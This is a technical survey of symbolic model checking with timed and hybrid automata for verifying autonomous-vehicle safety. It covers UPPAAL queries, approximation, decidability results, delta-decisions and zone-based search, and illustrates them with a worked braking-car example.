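# Symbolic model checking of hybrid automata for autonomous-vehicle safety: what exhaustive exploration shows and where it stops

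## Vehicle models, automata and the questions put to them

Model checking verifies a system by computer. An engineer writes a model of the system and a property the model should have, and a program called a model checker searches the model's behaviours to determine whether the property holds. If it doesn't, most model checkers also print a counterexample, a run of the model that violates the property. Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Queille and Sifakis in France independently devised the method in the early 1980s for systems with finitely many states (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, *Model Checking*, 2009). Researchers have since extended it to systems in which time and physical motion matter, including self-driving vehicles.

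A model of an autonomous vehicle usually covers the vehicle, its controller and the surrounding traffic, and the main property of interest is that no collision occurs. The controller is software that switches between discrete states, while the vehicle's position, speed and heading change continuously. Most of the difficulty comes from combining the two in one model that can still be searched exhaustively.

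The search is exhaustive, so a positive answer covers every run that the model permits, whatever the order of events. A thousand test drives or simulations would examine only a thousand runs. The drawback of exhaustive search is known as state explosion. A system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ states, so ten components with ten states each can have ten billion.

The search is symbolic when the program works with descriptions of whole sets of states instead of listing the states one by one. Clarke and colleagues date the breakthrough to 1987, when Kenneth McMillan realized that compact formulas could represent the states and transitions of a circuit. Researchers later checked systems with more than 10²⁰ states this way. Real-valued quantities, such as time or distance, require a symbolic description because their possible values cannot all be listed. In *The Theory of Hybrid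 Automata*, Henzinger gives the example of the formula 1 ≤ x ≤ 5, which is a finite description of infinitely many numbers.

### Timed automata

A timed automaton is a finite state machine with clocks. Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, gave the founding account, and the version in use today has these parts:

- a finite set of locations, one of them initial;
- a finite set of clocks, which start at zero and all advance at rate one;
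- edges between locations, each with a guard, which is a condition on the clocks that must hold when the automaton takes the edge, and a list of clocks that the edge resets to zero;
- for each location an invariant, a condition on the clocks that must hold for as long as the automaton stays there.

Guards and invariants compare clocks, or differences between clocks, with integers. A state consists of a location and the values of all clocks, and it can change in two ways. During a delay, all clocks increase by the same amount and the location stays the same. When the automaton takes an edge, no time passes, the location changes and some clocks return to zero.

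*Model Checking Real-Time Systems*, by Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues, uses a computer mouse as an example of a timed automaton. The first press of the button resets a clock x. A second press while x < 300 milliseconds counts as a double click. If there is no second press in that time, the automaton emits a single click at x = 300, and the invariant x ≤ 300 prevents it from waiting longer.

Alur and Dill used real-valued clocks rather than letting time advance in whole ticks, because the modeller would have to fix the size of a tick in advance and physical events can happen between ticks. A pedestrian can step into the road 2.37 time units after the last sensor reading as easily as after 2. Whole ticks would have kept the number of states finite, but with real-valued clocks the automaton has infinitely many states, so the search has to be symbolic.

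Beginners tend to confuse guards with invariants, which is a serious mistake in a safety model. A guard permits the automaton to take an edge, while an invariant limits how long it can stay in a location. Behrmann, David and Larsen (2004), in *A Tutorial on Uppaal*, show the difference on an automaton with one location and one edge that leads back to it and resets the clock x. With the guard x ≥ 2 and the invariant x ≤ 3, the automaton must take the edge between 2 and 3 time units after each reset. If the modeller deletes the invariant and changes the guard to 2 ≤ x ≤ 3, the automaton may wait until x exceeds 3, after which it can never take the edge. If the edge represented braking, the second model would allow the car never to brake.

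UPPAAL, the subject of that tutorial, is a model checker that Uppsala University and Aalborg University developed together and first released in 1995. Its models are networks of timed automata that run in parallel, with all their clocks advancing at the same rate. Two automata can take an edge together by synchronising on a channel. For example, an edge marked `stop!` in one pairs with an edge marked `stop?` in the other. The network's location is a vector of the automata's current locations.

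In the tutorial's main example, several trains share a bridge that only one may occupy at a time. An approaching train signals the controller, which can stop it only within the next 10 time units. A train that is not stopped reaches the bridge at most 20 units after its signal and takes 3 to 5 units to cross. The model has no positions or speeds, and Behrmann and colleagues represent a train's stopping distance by the 10-unit limit.

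### Hybrid automata

A hybrid automaton keeps the locations, edges, guards and invariants of a timed automaton, but its variables need not be clocks. They follow differential equations, which may differ between locations, and an edge may set a variable to a new value. Henzinger's first example is a thermostat with one variable, the temperature x. The temperature falls according to x' = −0.1x in the location Off and rises according to x' = 5 − 0.1x in On, where x' is the rate of change of x. The guard allows the heater to come on once the temperature is below 19 degrees, and the invariant forces it on at 18. If every variable has the rate x' = 1 and the conditions are the simple comparisons described above, the hybrid automaton is a timed automaton. *Unfolding Continuous Time* (2026) and *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) still build on these elements.

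For a vehicle moving in a plane, the usual equations are

x' = v cos θ, y' = v sin θ, θ' = ω,

where x and y give the position, v is the speed, θ the heading and ω the rate of turning. Gu, Marinescu and colleagues, in *Towards a Two-layer Framework for Verifying Autonomous Vehicles*, use them for a driverless wheel loader, a machine that shifts earth and rock on construction sites. Their automaton for its forward motion has the locations Idle, Acc, Constant and Dec. In Idle position and speed have rate zero, in Acc the speed grows, and when it reaches its maximum the automaton moves to Constant, where different equations apply. A brake signal takes it to Dec.

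Henzinger also gives a railway example in which, unlike in the bridge example, the train has a position. The train signals its approach 1000 m before a road crossing, and from there its speed may lie anywhere between 30 and 50 m/s. The controller orders the gate down within u seconds of the signal, and the gate turns through 90 degrees at 9 degrees per second. The gate must be shut whenever the train is within 10 m of it. At its top speed of 50 m/s, the train covers the first 990 m in 19.8 s. The gate takes 10 s to close, so u can be at most 9.8 s. The controller involves only timing, and Henzinger notes that a timed automaton with one clock can model it once u is a known number, while the train and the gate also involve motion.

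Arithmetic is enough to settle this case because only the fastest train matters. No algorithm can decide reachability for all hybrid automata, which is why much of the work on vehicles involves choosing which parts of the motion to keep in the model.

### A car that has to brake

A small example with a car has the same division. The controller reads its sensors once every sampling period, which is 5 time units of 0.1 s each. An obstacle can appear in the car's path at any moment, and the controller detects it at the next sample. The brakes engage 1 to 3 units after that. The car drives straight ahead at 10 m/s until the brakes engage, then slows down at 5 m/s².

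Two clocks suffice. Clock x measures the time since the last sample, and clock y the time since the obstacle appeared. (From here on x and y are clocks; the car's position is s, and since the car does not turn, s' = v.)

| Location | Invariant on the clocks | Edges | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | x ≤ 5 | at x = 5, sample: reset x, stay in Cruise; at any moment, obstacle appears: reset y, go to Unseen | s' = v, v' = 0 |
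| Unseen | x ≤ 5 | at x = 5, sample: reset x, go to React | s' = v, v' = 0 |
| React | x ≤ 3 | from x = 1 on: go to Brake | s' = v, v' = 0 |
| Brake | none | none | s' = v, v' = −5 m/s² until v = 0 |

The first three columns define a timed automaton, and adding the fourth makes it a hybrid automaton. If an obstacle appears at the same instant as a sample, the model allows the sample to come first and miss the obstacle, or to come second and detect it. No edge resets y after the obstacle has appeared, so the value of y on entering Brake is the response time.

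The car's total stopping distance is the distance it covers before braking plus its braking distance. At 10 m/s it covers one metre per time unit of 0.1 s, and braking from that speed takes 2 s and 10 m. If the response takes r units, the car therefore stops r + 10 metres beyond where it was when the obstacle appeared. A symbolic search can find the largest possible r, which depends only on the clocks, while the 10 metres come from the differential equation.

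Current versions of UPPAAL accept models from all four columns. But according to *UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the tool analyses differential equations by simulation and by statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from random runs. Its symbolic engines can handle at most stopwatches, which are clocks that can be halted and resumed. Gu and colleagues separated their two layers in the same way. They kept exhaustive checking possible for the discrete layer, which plans routes on a grid, and accepted probabilistic results for the layer with the moving vehicle.

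### Three queries

An engineer puts a question to UPPAAL as a query, a short formula about states and runs. UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* defines several forms, of which three matter most here:

- `A[] p`: does p hold in every reachable state?
- `E<> p`: does some run reach a state where p holds?
- `E[] p`: does some run keep p true throughout?

The first is a safety query and the other two are existence queries. `A[] p` is true exactly when `E<> not p` is false, so the same search can prove safety or find a collision. It can stop at the first colliding state, but it must cover the whole state space to prove safety.

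For the braking car, the query `A[] (Unseen or React) imply y <= d` checks whether the brakes always engage within d units of the obstacle's appearance. If a typing error changes the guard on the edge to Brake from x ≥ 1 to x ≥ 4, the invariant of React stops time at x = 3, so the edge is never enabled and the model freezes with the car still at full speed. The safety query still returns yes for the same d, because no state with a larger y is reachable. The reachability query `E<> Brake` returns no, which reveals the error. Behrmann and colleagues recommend such queries as sanity checks.

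`E[] not collision` is a much weaker property than `A[] not collision`. The braking-car model would satisfy the weaker property even if the car had no brakes, because the model includes a run in which no obstacle ever appears.

### Over- and under-approximation

A model that omits or simplifies part of a system no longer has exactly the system's behaviours. An over-approximation contains every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones. An under-approximation contains only real behaviours and may miss some. In the braking example, the real delay between sample and brakes is 1 to 3 units, so a model with a delay of 0 to 4 is an over-approximation and a model with a delay of exactly 2 is an under-approximation.

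| Verdict on the model | If it over-approximates | If it under-approximates |
|---|---|---|
| `A[] p`: yes | true of the real system | inconclusive |
| `A[] p`: no | inconclusive | false of the real system |
| `E<> p` or `E[] p`: yes | inconclusive | true of the real system |
| `E<> p` or `E[] p`: no | false of the real system | inconclusive |

Safety proofs rely on the first row. Clarke and colleagues state as a theorem that if a property of all runs holds for a model with extra behaviours, it also holds for the original. The second row is why false alarms occur. A counterexample from an over-approximation may be one of the impossible runs (a spurious counterexample), so the engineer has to replay it on the more exact model before believing it.

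Over-approximation is also the standard way to simplify motion. Henzinger describes dividing the state space into regions and, within each region, replacing the differential equation with a lower and an upper bound on the rate of change. Suppose a car brakes steadily from 10 m/s to a stop in 2 s. With one region, covering speeds from 0 to 10 m/s, the upper bound on braking distance is 20 m. Two regions, split at 5 m/s, reduce the bound to 15 m, and four equal regions reduce it to 12.5 m, against a true distance of 10 m. If the car has 14 m left when the brakes engage, the first two models allow a collision that cannot happen, while the third is precise enough to prove that the car stops in time. Adding regions reduces false alarms but makes the search longer.

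UPPAAL has options that approximate during the search. One merges sets of clock values into a larger set that encloses them, which is often much faster but can add states. Another records visited states in a fixed-size hash table, where two different states can share an entry, so the search may skip the second. When the approximation makes a verdict inconclusive, the tool marks the property yellow instead of green or red.

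Some models both include behaviours that cannot occur and omit behaviours that can, so neither column applies. Modelling the braking delay as 0 to 2 units, for example, would include delays that never occur and omit those between 2 and 3. Rounding every position to the nearest metre has the same effect, since it moves some cars towards the obstacle and others away from it.

A model checker cannot establish whether a model over-approximates a particular car, because that depends on the car's actual behaviour. As Dolog and colleagues write, "Verifying a model is not verifying the real system." A car that brakes at only 4 m/s² on a wet road needs 12.5 m to stop, 2.5 m more than the braking example allows, and no query to that model will reveal this difference.

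## 1990 to 1995: which timed and hybrid automata can be decided

A problem is decidable if some algorithm halts with the right answer on every input. The problem here is reachability, or whether some run of an automaton reaches a given location. A search through finitely many states always stops, but an automaton with real-valued clocks has infinitely many. Alur and Dill proposed timed automata in 1990 and showed that a finite search is still enough to decide reachability for these automata. By 1995 it was clear that very small additions to the model can make reachability undecidable.

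### Regions

Alur and Dill's proof sorts clock values into finitely many classes, called regions, so that all values in one region allow the same sequences of edges. For each clock, let c be the largest integer with which the model or the query compares it. Two assignments of values to the clocks belong to the same region if they agree on the following:

- the integer part of each clock, except that all values above the clock's own c count as the same;
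- which of the clocks that are not above their c have a fractional part of zero;
- the order of the fractional parts of those clocks.

The clocks' integer parts, and which fractional parts are zero, determine which guards currently hold. Comparing x with an integer cannot distinguish 2.4 from 2.9, and if the model never compares x with anything above 5, it makes no difference whether x is 6 or 600. The order of the fractional parts determines which clock will reach its next integer first. With x = 0.7 and y = 0.3, the automaton can take an edge with the guard x = 1 and later one with the guard y = 1. With the values swapped, y has already passed 1 when x reaches it, so that sequence is impossible unless an edge resets y. In *Model checking timed automata*, Bouyer and Laroussinie draw the resulting regions for two clocks as a grid of unit squares, each cut in two by a diagonal, because every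 point moves diagonally as time passes.

The search then runs on a finite region automaton, whose states are pairs of a location and a region. To find a state's successors, the algorithm lets time pass from region to region, picks one in which a guard holds, and applies the resets. In the braking car, suppose an obstacle appears 2.4 units after a sample, so x = 2.4 and y = 0. As time passes, x reaches 3 first, and then y reaches 1. An obstacle that appears at x = 2.1 or x = 2.9 leads through the same regions in the same order, so a single path covers every value of x between 2 and 3. The path doesn't record exact delays, but it exists only if some real delays produce it. A location is therefore reachable in the timed automaton exactly when it is reachable in the region automaton.

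Alur and Dill bound the number of regions by

|X|! · 2^|X| · ∏(2c + 2),

where |X| is the number of clocks and the product has one factor for each clock. A single clock can be at one of c + 1 integers, in one of c gaps between them, or above c, which makes 2c + 2 possibilities. The factorial counts the orders of the fractional parts, and the power of two allows for ties. In the braking car the largest constant for x is 5, and a query about whether y can exceed 8 sets the constant for y to 8. The bound is 2! · 2² · 12 · 18 = 1,728 regions for each location. A direct count gives only 296, since the formula also counts orderings for clocks that have no fractional part to compare.

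Adding a third clock with the constant 8 raises the bound to 186,624. Finer constants also raise it, because the method requires integers and a modeller with fractional constants has to multiply all the constants by a common denominator. If the braking-car model used milliseconds, with constants of 500 and 800, the bound for two clocks would be about 12.8 million.

Reachability for timed automata is PSPACE-complete, meaning that an algorithm can solve it with memory polynomial in the size of the model, and that it is at least as hard as any other problem solvable within such a limit. This much memory is enough, even though the path may be extremely long, because the algorithm can guess the path one region at a time and store only the current region and a step counter. *Reachability in timed automata* (Srivathsan, 2022) gives an example with three clocks, in which one edge resets x whenever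 x = 1, another resets y whenever y = 1, and the exit requires x = 0, y = 0 and z = 100. The automaton has to take both resetting edges at each of the 100 time units before it can leave. Replacing 100 with a million adds four digits to the model and lengthens the shortest path to two million steps. The problem remains PSPACE-complete with only two clocks, and practical tools reduce the work by searching with zones, which can cover many regions at once.

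However, some questions about timed automata are undecidable. Alur and Dill proved that no algorithm can determine whether a timed automaton accepts every sequence of timed events. An engineer therefore can't, in general, check a model against a requirement written as an arbitrary timed automaton. Reachability also becomes undecidable if guards may add clocks together.

### Rectangular automata

In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, first presented in 1995, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) used a class of models called rectangular automata to locate the boundary of decidability. In each location of a rectangular automaton, every variable may follow any smooth curve whose slope stays within a given interval. Guards, invariants and newly assigned values are also intervals. The paper's example is a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 cm per second or rises by 1 to 3, depending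 on a valve. The train at the road crossing can be modelled the same way, as can a clock that runs up to 1% fast or slow.

A rectangular automaton is initialised if each variable gets a new value whenever its interval of rates changes. The new value comes from a fixed interval and doesn't depend on the old one. Reachability is decidable for initialised rectangular automata, again in polynomial memory. The proof turns an automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks. It replaces each variable with two that follow its lowest and highest possible values at constant rates, then rescales those rates to turn the variables into clocks.

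Vehicles rarely satisfy this condition. When the braking car goes from Cruise to Brake, the rate of its position s changes, so an initialised model would have to reset s to a value that doesn't depend on where the car was. Henzinger and colleagues proved that the condition can't be dropped in general without losing decidability.

| What the model contains besides ordinary clocks | Reachability |
|---|---|
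| Any number of rectangular variables, initialised and never compared with one another | decidable |
| One variable that switches between two rates and keeps its value | undecidable |
| One variable with a constant rate other than 1, which guards or invariants may compare with clocks | undecidable |
| One variable with a constant rate other than 1, and edges that copy one variable's value to another | undecidable |

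The second row includes stopwatches, so a single one is enough to make the problem undecidable. Earlier proofs had needed three.

### A computer made of clocks

The undecidability proof uses two-counter machines, which are programs with two counters that hold whole numbers of any size and instructions that add one, subtract one, or test for zero. These machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can determine for every one of them whether it eventually halts. Henzinger and colleagues turn any two-counter machine into an automaton with five clocks and one stopwatch that reaches a particular location exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that decided reachability for such automata would also solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

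In the stopwatch version, a clock with the value 2^(1−n) represents a counter with the value n, so counter values of 0, 1 and 2 become clock values of 2, 1 and 0.5. The automaton works in rounds of 4 time units and resets each clock to zero when that clock reaches 4, so a clock that nothing else resets ends each round with the value it had at the start.

Subtracting one from a counter means doubling its clock. Suppose the counter is at 2, so that clock c starts a round at 0.5. The doubling takes three rounds:

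1. Clock c reaches 4 after 3.5 units and returns to zero, and the automaton resets the stopwatch z at the same moment. Both end the round at 0.5.
2. The automaton halts z for 3.5 units, until c reaches 4 again, and lets it run for the remaining 0.5. Now z is 1.
3. The automaton copies z back to c by resetting c when z reaches 4. Now c is 1, which represents the counter value 1.

To add one to the counter, the automaton must halve c. It guesses a value, doubles it by the same method, and continues only if the result equals c. Wrong guesses lead to dead ends, but reachability covers every run, including the one with the right guess. To test for zero, the automaton checks whether c is 2 (zero) or at most 1 (nonzero).

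No variable in this construction exceeds 4, even though the counters can grow without limit. The construction stores large counter values as tiny clock values, which is possible because there are infinitely many real numbers between 0 and 4. Confining the car in a vehicle model to a short stretch of road therefore doesn't by itself make reachability decidable.

### What undecidability leaves open

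The theorem rules out a procedure that halts with the right answer for every automaton in the class, but it doesn't imply that any particular vehicle model is intractable. For instance, simple arithmetic was enough to settle the railway crossing and to find the car's 10 m braking distance.

Procedures that may not halt are still possible. Henzinger and colleagues describe one that computes the states reachable in one step, then in two, and so on, until it finds the target or no new states appear. It will find a collision if one is reachable, but may run forever if the model is safe. This can happen even for a timed automaton when a clock grows without bound, because each round then adds new values. Letting a clock above its largest relevant constant jump to any other value above that constant makes the search terminate, and this holds for every initialised rectangular automaton.

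Some undecidable problems become decidable when the total time of a run has a fixed limit. *On The Reachability Problem for Recursive Hybrid Automata with One and Two Players* (2014) lists reachability for a class of rectangular automata as one example. It also proves that reachability remains undecidable under such a limit for timed automata with recursive calls and at least five clocks.

### Whether noise removes the hard cases

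In the construction above, a counter at 8 corresponds to a clock value of about 0.0078, and a counter at 9 to about 0.0039. A timing error of 0.01 would make the two values indistinguishable. Many researchers therefore suspected that undecidability came from infinite precision, which no physical system has.

Fränzle (1999), in *Analysis of hybrid systems*, confirmed this suspicion with a theorem. His method for proving the safety of hybrid systems described by linear or polynomial formulas can fail only on models whose safety depends on the complete absence of noise. Suppose the car needs exactly 10 m to stop and starts to brake 10 m from an obstacle, and a collision means passing the obstacle's front surface. The exact model is safe because the car stops just as it touches the obstacle, but the slightest loss of braking power would cause a collision. With 11 m available, the model is robustly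 safe, meaning it stays safe under sufficiently small disturbances.

Asarin and Bouajjani explain in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* (2001) why robustness makes reachability decidable. One procedure searches the exact model for a run to the bad state. The other adds ever smaller noise and checks whether the bad state is still unreachable. If the system is robust, one of the two must eventually succeed. The clearest case is a Turing machine whose noise can alter any symbol more than n cells from the reading head. Only 2n + 1 symbols then matter at a time, which leaves finitely many configurations to check.

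Henzinger and Raskin (2000), in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, objected that imprecision alone doesn't make reachability decidable. They proved that it remains undecidable for rectangular automata that accept a run only if they also accept almost all sufficiently similar runs. Their proof represents each computation by a bundle of similar runs.

The two results are compatible because they treat noise differently. Henzinger and Raskin require only that the bundle have some positive width, so a longer computation can use a narrower one. Fränzle's result concerns systems that stay safe under disturbances of some fixed size throughout the run. Asarin and Bouajjani found that adding arbitrarily small noise to every system only reverses the difficulty, so that a search can confirm that a state is unreachable but may run forever if it is reachable. Assuming that the exact and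 noisy systems give the same answer makes the problem decidable.

That assumption is plausible for most engineered systems. Ratschan, in *Safety verification of non-linear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable*, relies on it for an algorithm that halts on every robust instance of a very general class of nonlinear systems. But *Approximated Symbolic Computations* (2013) points out that robust automata are not a natural model for systems with several stable states, where a small disturbance can change which one the system settles in. The difficulty also remains when timing is random, since *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (2020) proves that for hybrid systems with continuously distributed random delays, no algorithm can always estimate the probability of reaching a state to within a fixed error below one half.

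### Delta-decisions

An engineer may not know whether a model is robust, and a search on a fragile model may never end. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, avoid this problem by allowing an error of a chosen size δ > 0. Their algorithm takes a logical formula in which every variable ranges over a bounded interval, and it always halts with one of two answers: the formula is true, or a version that is harder to satisfy by δ is false. For example, x > δ is the harder version of x > 0. If both answers are correct, the algorithm may return either.

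Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, apply the idea to hybrid automata and implement it in a tool called dReach. Their formula describes a run to an unsafe state, with limits on the number of location changes and on the time spent in each location. The possible answers are:

- "safe": the exact model has no such run within the limits;
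- "δ-unsafe": such a run exists once every condition in the model may be violated by up to δ.

A "safe" answer holds for the original model with no numerical error, because the loosened model over-approximates it. A "δ-unsafe" answer doesn't establish that the original model can collide. For the car that needs 10 m to stop, with δ = 0.5 m applied only to the collision condition, the permitted answers are as follows.

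| Distance available | Collision in the exact model | Collision in the loosened model | Permitted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m | yes | yes | δ-unsafe |
| 10.3 m | no | yes | safe or δ-unsafe |
| 11 m | no | no | safe |

Gao and colleagues argue that engineers should treat a δ-unsafe system as unsafe, since real systems always face small disturbances. This is reasonable if δ is about as large as the disturbances the car will meet. But δ limits the change to each formula in the model, and the resulting change in the car's path can be larger. If the verdict at 10.3 m seems too cautious, the engineer can repeat the analysis with δ = 0.1 m, and the only permitted answer is then "safe". At exactly 10 m, "δ-unsafe" remains a permitted answer however small δ is.

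The method handles sines, exponentials and the solutions of most differential equations used in practice, including those for a turning vehicle. Exact reasoning about formulas with sines is already undecidable. With differential equations, the δ-version is PSPACE-complete, the same class as reachability for timed automata. Gao, Avigad and Clarke prove that the general problem is undecidable without the bounds or without δ, so both concessions are necessary. A "safe" answer for the next 10 seconds of driving therefore does not cover what happens after that.

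Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, remove both the error margin and the time limit for questions about whether some run reaches a target. In their logic, claims to be proved must be strict inequalities, such as x > 0 rather than x ≥ 0, so that every true claim stays true under small enough disturbances. For instance, a controller can't test whether a sensor value is exactly 5, but it can test whether the value lies between 4.9 and 5.1. They prove that every true reachability statement of this form has a proof that a computer can find, even if the run is arbitrarily long. The theorem gives no such guarantee for safety queries.

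## 1995 to 2012: how UPPAAL searches a symbolic state space

Regions make reachability decidable for timed automata, but there are usually too many to search in practice. UPPAAL searches with zones instead, which are usually far fewer. In *Timed Automata*, Bengtsson and Yi give the example of a light switch whose zone graph has 8 symbolic states, while its region graph has more than 50.

### Zones and their matrices

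A zone is the set of clock values that satisfy a list of bounds, each on one clock or on the difference between two clocks. A symbolic state combines a zone with a location vector and exact values for the integer variables. When the braking car's controller detects the obstacle, the location is React and the zone is x = 0, 0 ≤ y ≤ 5. This one symbolic state represents every run in which the obstacle appeared between 0 and 5 time units earlier.

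The tool stores a zone as a difference bound matrix. It adds a reference clock, written 0, whose value is always zero, so that every bound has the form a − b ≤ n. The bound x ≤ 3 becomes x − 0 ≤ 3, and y ≥ 1 becomes 0 − y ≤ −1. (A marker bit stored with each bound records whether it is strict, with < in place of ≤.) Each entry of the matrix is the largest permitted value of the row's clock minus the column's clock. While the car waits in React for its brakes to engage, the matrix is:

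| Row minus column | 0 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **x** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **y** | 8 | 5 | 0 |

The bottom row means that y is at most 8 and exceeds x by at most 5. The top row means that neither clock is negative.

Different lists of bounds can describe the same zone. The zone above stays the same without the bound y ≤ 8, because x ≤ 3 and y − x ≤ 5 already imply it. To compare zones reliably, UPPAAL first puts each one in canonical form by tightening every bound as far as possible without changing the zone.

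Bengtsson and Yi explain this tightening as a shortest-path problem. The clocks are the nodes of a graph, and each bound a − b ≤ n is an arrow from b to a with length n. The tightest bound on y − 0 is the length of the shortest path from 0 to y, which here runs through x and has length 3 + 5 = 8. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds all the shortest paths in time that grows with the cube of the number of clocks. A cycle with a negative total length means the bounds contradict each other. For instance, x ≤ 3 and x ≥ 4 form a cycle of length 3 − 4 = −1, so the zone is empty.

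### Four operations and the braking car

The search needs four operations on these matrices:

- **Delay** deletes the upper bound on every clock and keeps the bounds on differences, because all clocks advance at the same rate.
- **Intersection with a guard or invariant** replaces a bound if the new one is tighter, then tightens any other bound that depends on it.
- **Reset** gives a clock the bounds of the reference clock.
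- **Inclusion** compares two canonical matrices entry by entry. One zone lies inside another if none of its bounds is looser.

According to *Zone-based verification of timed automata* (Bouyer, Gastin and colleagues, 2022), a delay or a single reset takes time proportional to the number of clocks, and an inclusion test or an intersection with a single bound takes time proportional to its square. Delays, resets and intersections change the matrix, but each can leave it in canonical form without running the full cubic algorithm. The tool does need that algorithm after extrapolation, a step explained below, because extrapolation does not preserve the canonical form.

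For the braking car, the operations give this sequence of zones:

| Event | Operations | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | x = y = 0 |
| Driving in Cruise | delay, invariant x ≤ 5 | x = y, 0 ≤ x ≤ 5 |
| Obstacle appears | reset y | y = 0, 0 ≤ x ≤ 5 |
| Waiting in Unseen | delay, invariant x ≤ 5 | 0 ≤ y ≤ x ≤ 5 |
| Sample detects it | guard x = 5, reset x | x = 0, 0 ≤ y ≤ 5 |
| Waiting in React | delay, invariant x ≤ 3 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 3, 0 ≤ y − x ≤ 5 |
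| Brakes engage | guard x ≥ 1 | 1 ≤ x ≤ 3, 0 ≤ y − x ≤ 5 |

In canonical form, the last zone also contains the bounds 1 ≤ y ≤ 8, so the worst-case response time is 8 units, or 0.8 s. This happens when the obstacle appears just after a sample and the brakes then take the full 3 units to engage.

An engineer can find this number by checking `A[] (Unseen or React) imply y <= 8`, which returns yes, and then repeating the query with 7, which returns no. According to UPPAAL's *Changelog*, the developers added a `sup` query in March 2009. It finds the largest value an expression takes, so the engineer no longer has to guess a bound.

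The search returns only a time, so the engineer has to calculate the stopping distance separately. At 10 m/s, the car travels 8 m in 0.8 s and another 10 m while braking, so it stops 18 m past its position when the obstacle appeared. At 15 m/s, the search would still return 8 units because the timed automaton doesn't include speed or deceleration, but the car would need 34.5 m to stop, 12 m before braking and 22.5 m while braking.

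### The waiting list and the passed list

The braking car has only one route from Cruise to Brake. In a larger model many edges may leave each location, so the tool keeps a list of symbolic states that it still has to explore and another of those it has finished. Larsen, Pettersson and Yi (1997), in *UPPAAL in a nutshell*, published the algorithm, which in slightly expanded form is:

```
waiting := { (initial location vector, initial zone) }
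passed  := { }

while waiting is not empty:
    take some (l, D) from waiting
    if (l, D) contains a target state:
        return "reachable"
    if no (l, E) in passed has D inside E:
        add (l, D) to passed
        for each edge that leaves l:
            (m, F) := successor of (l, D) along the edge
            if F is not empty:
                add (m, extrapolate(F)) to waiting

return "not reachable"
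```

To compute a successor, UPPAAL intersects the zone with the guard, performs the resets, lets time pass and applies the invariant of the new location. For a query `A[] p`, it searches for a state in which p is false. The `extrapolate` step guarantees that the loop ends.

The inclusion test prevents repeated work. If a stored zone contains the new one, the search can discard the new state, because every location the car can reach from it is also reachable from the stored state. Bouyer and colleagues identify this test as the most computationally demanding part of each step, because the tool may have to compare a new zone with every stored zone for the same location.

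The order in which the loop takes states from the waiting list affects the search time and which counterexample the tool finds, but not the answer of a complete search. Breadth-first search, which takes the oldest entry first, finds a counterexample with the fewest edges. UPPAAL's *Options Menu* recommends breadth-first search when the tool must cover the whole state space, and random depth-first search when the engineer expects a counterexample.

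The passed list usually determines how much memory a run needs. A matrix for 20 clocks has 441 entries, but many follow from others. For example, x − y < 2 and y − z < 5 imply x − z < 7. Larsen and colleagues reduced memory use by storing only a minimal set of bounds. Bengtsson and Yi point out that each stored bound then takes twice the space, since the tool must also record which clocks it concerns, so the method saves memory only if more than half of the bounds are redundant.

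### Why the search needs extrapolation

Without extrapolation, the search of the braking-car model would never finish. The controller samples every 5 units, and no edge resets y until an obstacle appears. In Cruise, the difference y − x is therefore 0 before the first sample, then 5, 10, 15 and so on. Each difference gives a new zone, and none of these zones lies inside another, so the inclusion test never discards one.

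Extrapolation enlarges zones so that only finitely many different ones remain. For each clock, it uses the largest constant, k, that the model or query compares with that clock. It deletes upper bounds greater than k and weakens lower bounds greater than k to "more than k". For the braking car, k is 5 for x and 8 for y. The zone with y − x = 10 therefore becomes y − x > 8. The zone after the next sample becomes the same zone, so the search discards the duplicate. The passed list ends up with six symbolic states, three for Cruise and one each for Unseen, React and Brake.

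An enlarged zone contains clock values that no run produces, such as x = 0 and y = 9 in Cruise. They don't change the answer here, because every condition in the model and the query gives the same result for y = 9 as for y = 10. Bouyer and colleagues state the general theorem that the extrapolated search finds exactly the reachable locations if guards compare only single clocks with constants.

Cruise does not need even three zones, because the car resets y before anything depends on its value. A tool can exploit this by computing separate constants for each location. In Srivathsan's example, one guard compares a clock with a million. Using a separate constant for each location, rather than one for the whole model, reduces the search from at least a million symbolic states to three.

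### Guards that compare two clocks

UPPAAL also allows guards on the difference between two clocks. If x and y measure the time since two vehicles entered a junction, the guard x − y ≥ 3 requires the first to have entered at least 3 time units before the second. Bouyer (2002), in *Timed Automata May Cause Some Troubles*, showed that the standard extrapolation, which UPPAAL and the model checker Kronos used, can give wrong answers for models with such guards.

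Bengtsson and Yi illustrate the error with three clocks, x, y and z, and locations S0 to S3:

1. The edge from S0 to S1 resets z.
2. The edge from S1 to S2 requires y > 2 and resets y.
3. The edge from S2 to S3 requires x < z + 1 and z < y + 1.

No edge resets x, so x − y > 2 in S2. The last edge requires x − y < 2, so no run can reach S3. But the largest constant for x is 1, so extrapolation weakens x − y > 2 to x − y > 1. The enlarged zone contains the point x = 1.5, y = 0, z = 0.8, which satisfies the last guard, so the search wrongly marks S3 as reachable.

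Errors of this kind only add behaviour, so if the flawed search found no collision, none was reachable in the model. But it could report a collision that cannot happen, or report that `E<> goal` holds when no run reaches the goal. The second error is more serious for an engineer who uses the resulting trace as a driving plan.

Bouyer also proved that larger constants would not solve the problem, and called it "hopeless" to look for a correct forward search based on such an operator. The proof uses an automaton with four clocks and a loop. x₂ − x₁ equals x₄ − x₃ after any number of passes through the loop, while the gap between the two pairs grows by 2 with each pass. The edge after the loop requires x₂ − x₁ > 2 and x₄ − x₃ < 2, which cannot both hold if the differences are equal. An extrapolation that produces only finitely many zones must eventually produce one that does not preserve the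 equality, and the edge then appears to be possible.

According to the *Changelog*, the developers responded in September 2002 by correcting the constants for models with up to three clocks and warning that the analysis of larger models with difference guards was an over-approximation. In June 2003 they extended this warning to all models with difference guards.

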